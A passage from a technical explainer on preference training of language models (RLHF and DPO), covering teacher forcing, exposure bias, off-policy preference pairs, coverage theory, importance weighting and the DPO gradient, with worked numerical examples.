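# Training and testing language models on preferences between responses they would not write themselves

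## How a model is scored on responses it did not write

Preference training is one of the last stages of making a chatbot. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions and train it on many comparisons, each with a prompt, two finished responses and a label for the better one. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward the responses labeled better. Developers also test the model on such comparisons by checking whether it gives the better response the higher probability.

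In both training and testing, the two responses usually exist beforehand, and another model or a person often wrote them. Once deployed, the model writes its own responses, which may look very different. This mismatch affects what training does to the model and limits what anyone can infer from test scores. The reasons depend on what it means for a model to assign a probability to text it did not write.

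### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, that gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

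where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the policy in this setting is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, then a full stop 0.5, then the end of the response 0.9. The response "Paris." has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Real responses are far longer, averaging 305 tokens in *UltraFeedback*, a large preference dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Even if every token in a response of that length had a probability of 0.5, the response would have a probability of about $10^{-92}$. Programs therefore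 add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each further token can only lower it. A long response may therefore get a lower probability than a short one even if every token in it is natural. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the better response in a pair is usually the longer one, so raw probabilities put it at a disadvantage. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but deployed models generate responses by sampling, and it is unclear how to sample from the resulting quantity.

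### Teacher forcing and free generation

In free generation, a model draws a token from its distribution and adds it to the text. It then computes a new distribution from the longer text and repeats the process.

In teacher forcing, someone supplies the complete response in advance, and the model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the fifth word of the response is "however" and the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand, the program records that probability and keeps "however" in the context for the next prediction, as if the model had chosen it. The words after it may then get quite high probabilities because they fit the new context. A model can therefore assign high probabilities to most of the tokens in a response and still have almost no chance of producing that response itself.

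Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given responses, both use teacher forcing. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the loss compares the model's predictions with the data at every step and never involves the model's own generation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) stresses that the next input is always the true token, however wrong the prediction was. In free generation, nothing corrects the model's mistakes. One odd token creates a context slightly unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction a little less reliable, and so on. This gap between training and use is called exposure bias.

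Lambert uses a bound from research on imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, to show how badly errors can compound. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate per step on the expert's own path, and $L$ the number of steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected total would be $\epsilon L$. But an early error can put the learner in an unfamiliar situation and lead to errors at every remaining step, so the total can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. With one error per ten thousand steps and a response of 1,000 tokens, the expected total is 0.1 errors in the first case and can reach roughly 100 in the second. Training the learner on the paths it takes itself, with the expert's corrections, can reduce the growth to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats the bound as an analogy for language models because it assumes that each action simply agrees or disagrees with the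 expert's, whereas a language model outputs a whole distribution.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters for text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports measurements on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model first trained on a larger teacher model's reasoning texts. On the teacher's texts, the small model was markedly less confident than the teacher. The paper also compares the small model's next-token predictions after its own text with those after the teacher's, and interprets the results as a clear sign of exposure bias. The results do suggest that a model's predictions depend on who wrote the preceding text, but low confidence on the teacher's text is weaker evidence that errors accumulate in text the small model writes itself.

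*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work by Schmidt from 2019 that questions the size of this compounding effect in open-ended generation. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) accepts that the effect may be minor for text, but found a considerable drop in quality for audio, where a model may predict several tokens in parallel at each step and so has more chances to get one wrong. The size of the effect is unsettled, but the concern about preference data does not depend on it, because a teacher-forced probability measures the model's predictions along someone else's text, and the model may never generate most of that text itself.

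### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing" (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The labels mean only that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, so both may be right or both wrong.

People also disagree about which is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with the company's paid labellers only about 63% of the time. A model of preferences therefore has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response winning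 depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the chance.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this model to work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, sample pairs of responses from the result, and ask people to label them. On these pairs they train a reward model, a separate network that outputs one number per response, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. Then the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm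 makes high-scoring responses more probable. The aim of this last phase is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

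In this procedure, the starting version of the policy writes the pairs of responses, and the current version writes the responses that the reward model scores.

### DPO, and how it does without writing

Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so for each prompt they combine into the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Now define a new distribution,

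$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the objective for a prompt becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it by the exponential of the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^5$, or about 148.

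Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible text. But one can solve the equation for the reward,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each response an implicit reward,

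$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which measures how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. Asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable then yields the DPO loss. For a single pair it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

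For each pair, the loss depends on four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Teacher forcing provides all four without the policy having to generate any text. Lambert notes that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and store them.

The loss can fall while the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one. In a made-up example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −180. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −195 and −190, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −1.0, and the loss drops to 0.20. The rejected response is still about 148 times as probable as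 the chosen one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues distinguish between comparing implicit rewards and comparing plain probabilities. They regard the plain probabilities as more important in practice, because a deployed model samples from them.

The derivation also switches from an average over responses that the policy writes, in the RLHF objective, to an average over responses in a dataset, in the DPO loss. The algebra connecting the two is sound, but it concerns the ideal policy, whose implicit reward is correct for every possible response. A dataset contains perhaps two responses per prompt, and the loss has no term for any of the others. How much this hurts the trained policy depends on which responses the dataset contains.

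### Where the responses come from

In the method of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model, which is the policy's starting point, generates both responses. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than collect new labels. If the model that generated a dataset's responses is not available, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses so that it resembles the source of the data. This reduces the mismatch, but the responses still come from a different source.

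HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is one of the best-known public datasets ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless). Paid workers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Nearly all the replies came from versions of one 52-billion-parameter language model. An early version supplied 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmfulness. Another 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmfulness came from the same model, with a reward model selecting from typically 16 replies. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, came from models already trained with RLHF, which the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

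Cui and colleagues wanted variety in UltraFeedback, so they used 17 models, from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They drew four at random for each of 63,967 instructions, and GPT-4 scored the 255,864 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They included weaker and stronger members of the same model family so that a family's style would not become a sign of quality.

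Other datasets fall between these. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the responses in BeaverTails come from one 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, those in SafeRLHF from several Alpaca-derived models of different sizes, and those in Chatbot Arena from 20 models. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently settled on chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

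A dataset with a single author is not self-generated for every model trained on it. The responses in HH-RLHF were close to the output of Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter model, but when a team trains a Llama or Mistral model on the dataset, both responses in every pair come from a different model.

### What "off-policy" can mean

Researchers call responses on-policy when the policy wrote them and off-policy when it did not. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from the model as it stands after its latest update. Lambert observes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same version of the model, such as the fine-tuned model just before preference training began. "Off-policy" has become vague in turn, and covers at least three situations that can have quite different effects.

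Both responses in a pair may have been written by other models or people. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) takes its off-policy responses from UltraFeedback and uses them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr and Phi-2, none of which is among the 17 models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses. These three models therefore learn from text they may predict poorly.

In a mixed pair, the policy wrote one response and someone else wrote the other. Wang and colleagues built mixed pairs by using GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones and responses from the model in training as the rejected ones. Because GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, any stylistic habit that distinguishes it from the smaller model also distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The policy could also easily produce the rejected response but might never produce the chosen one. In other mixed pairs, the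 policy's own response is the chosen one. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 drew responses from a pool that included the policy and other models, which can produce both mixed pairs and pairs in which the policy wrote neither response.

Finally, both responses may come from an older version of the same model. This happens in every DPO run on self-generated data, because the starting model writes the pairs and the first update then changes the policy slightly. Under the strict definition, the data are off-policy from then on. Bai and colleagues kept such data recent by updating weekly. Today's version could probably still produce a response that last week's version wrote, so it makes sense to count responses from a very recent version as self-generated and to reserve "borrowed" for text from other authors.

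Pairs that the policy did not write raise two questions, one about training and one about testing. In training, DPO changes the probabilities of particular texts, some of which the model had almost no chance of producing beforehand, so it is unclear how far the change carries over to the responses that the model does write. In testing, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, and measuring it requires only teacher forcing on fixed responses. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to those of a baseline model, so measuring it requires the policy to write. Only experiments can show whether a good result on one of these measures is a reason to expect a good result on the other.

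## How far borrowed responses lie from the model's own

People often say that the policy "would never generate" a borrowed response. This is useful only if it means that the response is improbable compared with what the policy normally writes, because almost any long text is very unlikely to be generated word for word, even one that the policy has just written.

### Surprise beyond the usual level

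The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.74 has a surprise of 0.3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.37 has a surprise of 1 nat. The negative log-probability of a response is the sum of the surprises of its tokens.

Suppose a policy writes a 200-token response with an average surprise of 0.3 nats per token. The response has a log-probability of −60, or a probability of about $10^{-26}$. A borrowed response of the same length that averages 1.0 nat per token has a log-probability of −200, or a probability of about $10^{-87}$. Even a billion samples would almost certainly not reproduce the policy's own response word for word. That response is still typical of the policy, which can write roughly $e^{60}$ different responses of about the same probability, and these together make up nearly all of its output.

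Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a formal version of this observation in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. At each position, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution is the expected surprise of the next token. In a long text generated by the model, the average surprise per token is almost always close to the average of these entropies, because tokens with more surprise than expected and tokens with less cancel out. If the surprise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats per token, the total over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √200, or about 10 nats. Most of the policy's own responses will then have log-probabilities between −80 and −40, and the borrowed response at −200 is 14 standard deviations from the middle of that range.

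Mudireddy and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.1 8B to check a few texts. The model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the expected surprise. A magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro were several standard deviations above it. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were below it, apparently because the model had memorised them. But even if a model gives each token of a book a probability of 99%, a text sampled from the model will depart from the book's wording after about 100 tokens on average.

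The figures of 0.3 and 1.0 nats are realistic. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B Instruct's own correct solutions with reference solutions. For the competition problems in MATH, the averages correspond to about 0.29 nats per token for the model's own solutions and 0.90 for the reference solutions. For the short Python tasks in MBPP, they correspond to about 0.15 and 1.57. The actual gap is probably smaller, because the team sampled up to 32 solutions per problem and kept the correct one with the least surprise.

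### Comparing probabilities in preference data

UltraFeedback, unlike MATH and MBPP, contains preference data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* used 2,000 of its prompts and compared two borrowed responses to each prompt with two from the policy, making four comparisons per prompt. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr and Phi-2, each before preference training, after a round on borrowed pairs and after a round on self-generated pairs. Across these nine versions, the policy gave its own response the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons.

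Training on borrowed pairs changed the share only slightly. It rose from 91.1% to 94.0% for Llama and from 88.8% to 89.6% for Zephyr, and fell from 87.0% to 84.3% for Phi-2. A round of DPO on other models' responses did not make the policy write like those models, at least in these runs.

However, the sampling settings favour the self-generated responses. The paper sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and discarded unlikely tokens, so these responses were more probable than the policy's unrestricted output would be. The paper also does not state whether it corrected for length, and without a correction shorter responses have an advantage. The percentages record only which response was more probable, so a gap of 1 nat counts the same as a gap of 140. They support the claim that borrowed responses are usually less probable, but not any claim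 about how much less. Low-probability responses can still be useful for training, since in the same paper borrowed pairs helped some models more than self-generated ones did.

### A few tokens can carry most of the excess

The borrowed response in the example has 140 nats more surprise than the policy's own. This excess could be spread evenly across the tokens or concentrated in a few. If 180 of the 200 tokens average 0.3 nats and the other 20 average 7.3, the total is again 200 nats. Those 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,500, account for the entire excess, and the policy predicts the other 180 as well as it predicts its own text.

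Real data look more like this second case. Wu and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to compute the probability of each token in the MBPP reference solutions. About 74% of the tokens had a probability above two thirds, but about 6% had a probability below one in a thousand. Those 6% alone add at least 0.43 nats to the average negative log-probability per token, which is more than the total average for the example's self-generated response.

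The average also hides how much a single token can matter. In a response of 200 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the average by only 0.07 nats, but it makes the whole response a million times less likely.

### What the usual measures miss

Most papers report either the average negative log-likelihood, which is the average surprise per token, or its exponential, the perplexity. In the example, the perplexities are 1.35 and 2.72. The two measures contain the same information, and neither shows which tokens are surprising or how long the response is. Both also need to be compared with the policy's average on similar responses of its own. If a policy averages 1.5 nats per token when it writes poems, a borrowed poem at 1.0 is more predictable to it than its own poems usually are.

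The KL divergence, which serves as the penalty in RLHF, compares whole distributions. If $\mu$ is the source of the borrowed responses and $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ is the average surprise of the source's responses under the policy minus their average surprise under the source. The subtraction removes the surprise due to the source's own variety, but it requires the source's probabilities. These do not exist for human writers, and companies seldom publish them for their models. The order of the arguments matters because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$ averages over the policy's responses instead of the source's.

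Because the divergence is an average, it can also be small even when two distributions differ enormously on some responses. Suppose one distribution gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it a probability $e^{100}$ times smaller. If they agree on almost everything else, their divergence is only about 0.1 nats.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 to 1 and uses no logarithms, so a single very improbable response cannot make it arbitrarily large. But for long responses it saturates near 1. If a classifier can tell which of two models wrote a response 99% of the time, the total variation between them is already at least 0.98, and further differences can hardly raise it. It is therefore more informative for comparing the choice of a single next token than for comparing whole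 responses.

### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar content

All these measures treat a response as a string of tokens, so they don't distinguish unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar ideas. A policy that usually opens with a friendly phrase will give a low probability to an answer that starts with the bare fact, just as a policy that gets the fact wrong will give a low probability to the correct name. Because style can differ in every sentence while content differs in a single token, a large total does not show that a response contains information the policy lacks.

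One way to separate the effect of wording from that of content is to change only the wording. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to rephrase the reference solutions in its own style. On MBPP, perplexity fell from 4.83 to 1.69, close to the 1.16 of the model's own solutions, which suggests that most of the excess came from the wording. On MATH, it fell only from 2.45 to 2.11, compared with 1.34 for the model's own solutions. Some of the remaining gap may come from unfamiliar reasoning, but the rephrased solutions also varied widely, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors the model introduced.

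Style alone can affect training. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), GPT-4 wrote an answer to each algebra problem and then paraphrased it, which gave sets of answers with the same meaning but different perplexities. A Mistral model trained on the lower-perplexity set reached 30% accuracy, compared with 23% for the higher-perplexity set. This was supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may behave differently.

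Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argue that perplexity is a poor measure of how familiar a response is. They define familiarity as the average similarity in meaning between a response and those the model would write. If only an exact copy counted as similar, this would reduce to the probability of the response. Perplexity therefore understates familiarity when the model would make the same point in other words. Perplexity can also overstate familiarity. Step-by-step or repetitive text often has low perplexity because each token follows easily from the last, even on tasks where the model rarely starts such an answer.

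Their alternative puts the model's own answer to another question into the prompt as an example of style, then measures perplexity. For Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, ordinary perplexity was lower for direct answers by Anthropic's Claude than for step-by-step ones (1.96 against 2.09), although training on the step-by-step answers gave better accuracy (62.7% against 59.2%). The new measure ranked them correctly. Over all tasks, selecting training data with it gave 64.2% accuracy, against an average of 63.0% across the candidate sources. The gain is small, and how well a model learns from a text is only indirect evidence of how familiar that text was.

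### Coverage

So far the comparison has run in one direction, from the borrowed responses to the policy's probabilities for them. For training it also matters whether the dataset represents the responses that the policy will write. The usual measure of this is coverage, defined by the largest ratio between two probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

A small $C$ means that the data source is not much less likely than the policy to write the responses that the policy is likely to write. A large $C$ means that the policy is likely to write some response that the dataset almost certainly lacks. $C$ does not measure how likely the policy is to write the responses in the dataset, so if half of a dataset comes from the policy, $C$ is at most 2, however strange the borrowed half is.

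Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to explain why offline methods such as DPO can fall behind online RLHF, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset, so $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They prove that DPO can guarantee a good result only if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every possible response a reasonable probability, a condition they call global coverage. Language models give almost every text some probability, but if the reference model gives one 200-token response a log-probability of −200, the bound is already about $10^{87}$. The guaranteed limit on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to this bound, so the guarantee is not useful in practice.

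A simplified version of the counterexample has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the dataset contains only those two. Suppose the ideal policy writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, while another policy writes A 54% of the time, B 36% and C 10%. The odds between A and B are 3 to 2 under both policies, and the DPO loss depends only on those odds, so it is the same for both. But the second policy sometimes writes C, which no one has compared with anything, and that policy's divergence from the reference model is infinite.

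Online RLHF would detect the problem, because its KL penalty is averaged over responses that the policy writes. One in ten of those responses would be C, and each would incur a huge penalty. Song and colleagues show that this penalty keeps the policy near the reference model as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy can beat the reference model's average reward by more than $2R'$. If the penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, exceeded that gain, the reference model would do better on the training objective, so the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. Online RLHF needs coverage only for policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage.

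The local region can still be wide. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on divergence is 20 nats, and even a modest divergence can allow an enormous probability ratio, so local coverage may be poor as well. The theorem also assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. The failure of DPO is a worst case, since the proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training will find it. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. Song and colleagues give an example where this raises the probability of the best response even though the dataset lacks it.

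Their experiments are at least consistent with the theory. They added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses that the policy writes during training, without collecting new preference labels. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts, the divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

### How coverage changes when the policy writes new data

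Song and colleagues treat the dataset as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes a new batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy. If the batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the ideal one. Its responses then cover the ideal policy better, which makes the next batch more informative and the next update more accurate.

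Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error in the learned parameters, $R$ a limit on how far the ideal parameters may lie from the starting ones, and $C$ the worst coverage of the ideal policy by any policy within that distance. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs required are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

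With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the offline method needs about a million pairs and the on-policy method about 39,000. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs offline training needs for every gain in precision. In on-policy training, it adds pairs mainly in the early rounds, though the first batch must still be on the order of $C$ pairs because the starting model generates it.

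The result depends on strong assumptions. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and come from a judge whose preferences are the true ones. With a biased judge, the policy converges on the judge's preferences instead. The policies must have a simple form in which a fixed list of features describes each response and training changes only the weights on those features. The ideal policy must have this form too, and its responses must vary in every feature. Real language models don't have fixed features, because they learn them and change them during training. Kim and colleagues also define $C$ by how much the features vary instead of by the raw probability ratio. This can make $C$ far smaller.

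The offline data here come from the starting model, so the theorem compares old self-generated responses with new ones. Kim and colleagues note that for responses from another model, that model's coverage replaces $C$, and it could be better or worse. Their theory does not favour purely self-generated data either. They design a sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to be as informative as possible about the features. It needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs it needs no longer depends on the starting model's coverage.

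### Why reweighting fails for long responses

Importance weighting is a standard statistical method for correcting data drawn from the wrong distribution. To estimate an average over the policy's responses using responses from another source, it multiplies each response's contribution by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. Responses that the policy is more likely to write than the source is then count for more, and the others for less. The estimate is correct on average, provided the source can write every response that the policy can.

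The weight for a text is the product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026) and *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) note that the variance of this weight can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Suppose the ratio for each token averages 1, typically differs from 1 by about 0.22, and is independent of the others. The squared ratio then averages 1.05, so the squared weight for a 200-token text averages $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. By a common rule of thumb, 60,000 weighted responses would then be as informative as only three or four sampled from the policy itself.

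Borrowed responses are usually much further than that. Suppose the other author gave the borrowed response in the 200-token example a log-probability of −60, the same as the policy gave its own response. The borrowed response's weight would be $e^{-140}$, which is practically zero. Almost all the weight belongs to responses that the policy would write and the other author almost never would, and a dataset of ordinary size is unlikely to contain one. Computing the weights also requires the other author's probabilities, which are often unavailable.

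Researchers have proposed several compromises, mostly for reinforcement learning, where the data come from a slightly older version of the policy and the mismatch is small. One is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the preceding text, which the older model wrote, and that the remaining error grows with the differences between the two models summed over the whole text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) instead multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token. This corrects for the preceding text and has less variance than the full product, but the product still gains a factor with every token. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios keeps the weights moderate but introduces a bias that, according to *VESPO*, depends on the length of the text.

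Dropping the weights removes this source of variance, but *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that doing so also introduces a bias that grows with the mismatch. Standard DPO doesn't use these weights. Some variants use weights that are much milder than the exact ratio. WPO, for example, gives more weight to pairs that are probable under the policy.

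## What a training step on an unlikely response changes

The DPO loss depends on the log-probabilities of the two responses, not on who wrote them. The gradient of the loss determines how a training step on responses the model didn't write changes its parameters.

### The DPO gradient

For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\lambda\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = \sigma\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big).$$

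Training moves against the gradient, so a step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $\lambda$ scales both pushes. It is 1/2 when the two implicit rewards are equal, approaches 1 when the rejected response's reward is much higher, and approaches 0 when the chosen response's reward is much higher. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, the weight is about 0.05, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weight.

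The weight depends only on how the two probabilities have changed since the start of training, not on how high they are. A borrowed pair with log-probabilities of −200 and −220 and a self-generated pair with log-probabilities of −60 and −62 both start with a weight of 1/2.

### Four responses with independent logits

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and the model stores a separate adjustable score, called a logit, for each. The probability of a response is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The model usually writes A (probability 0.60) or B (0.39). C (0.009) and D (0.001) are borrowed responses, and C is the better of the two.

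In this model, a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit by $\delta$, the learning rate times $\beta\lambda$, lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a small step also shifts every log-probability by $-\delta(p_w - p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows how the four log-probabilities change after a step on the borrowed pair, with C chosen, and after a step on the self-generated pair, with A chosen.

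| Response | Probability | Step on the borrowed pair | Step on the self-generated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.008δ | +0.79δ |
| B | 0.39 | −0.008δ | −1.21δ |
| C | 0.009 | +0.992δ | −0.21δ |
| D | 0.001 | −1.008δ | −0.21δ |

With $\delta = 0.1$, the step on the self-generated pair raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.646. The step on the borrowed pair lowers it from 0.60 to 0.5995, a change about one ninetieth as large. The borrowed pair has a full-sized gradient, and both steps change two logits by the same amount. But the borrowed pair's step acts on responses that the policy almost never writes, and it leaves the ratio between the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

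Enough of these steps would change what the policy writes. Once the logit of C has risen by 4.7 and that of D has fallen by 4.7, the policy writes C half the time. But C starts at a probability of nearly 1%, whereas a real borrowed response may start at $e^{-200}$. If each response had its own logit, a realistic amount of training on borrowed pairs would therefore leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged.

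### Generalisation through shared parameters

Training a language model on borrowed pairs, whose responses it would be unlikely to write, still changes its behaviour, because the same parameters produce all its responses. The effect comes mainly from generalisation, so it depends on which of the model's own responses it processes similarly to those in the pairs.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this influence into three factors. The first is how the loss pushes the model's predictions on the training text. The second is how similar the training text and the other text are to the model, measured by how far their gradients point in the same direction. The third comes from the model's current probabilities and keeps them adding up to one.

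To observe the influence, the researchers trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and on 5,000 from UltraFeedback, and recorded the log-probabilities of many other texts during training. The preference carried over to new wording. During DPO, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than its rephrasings of the rejected ones, although neither kind was in the training data.

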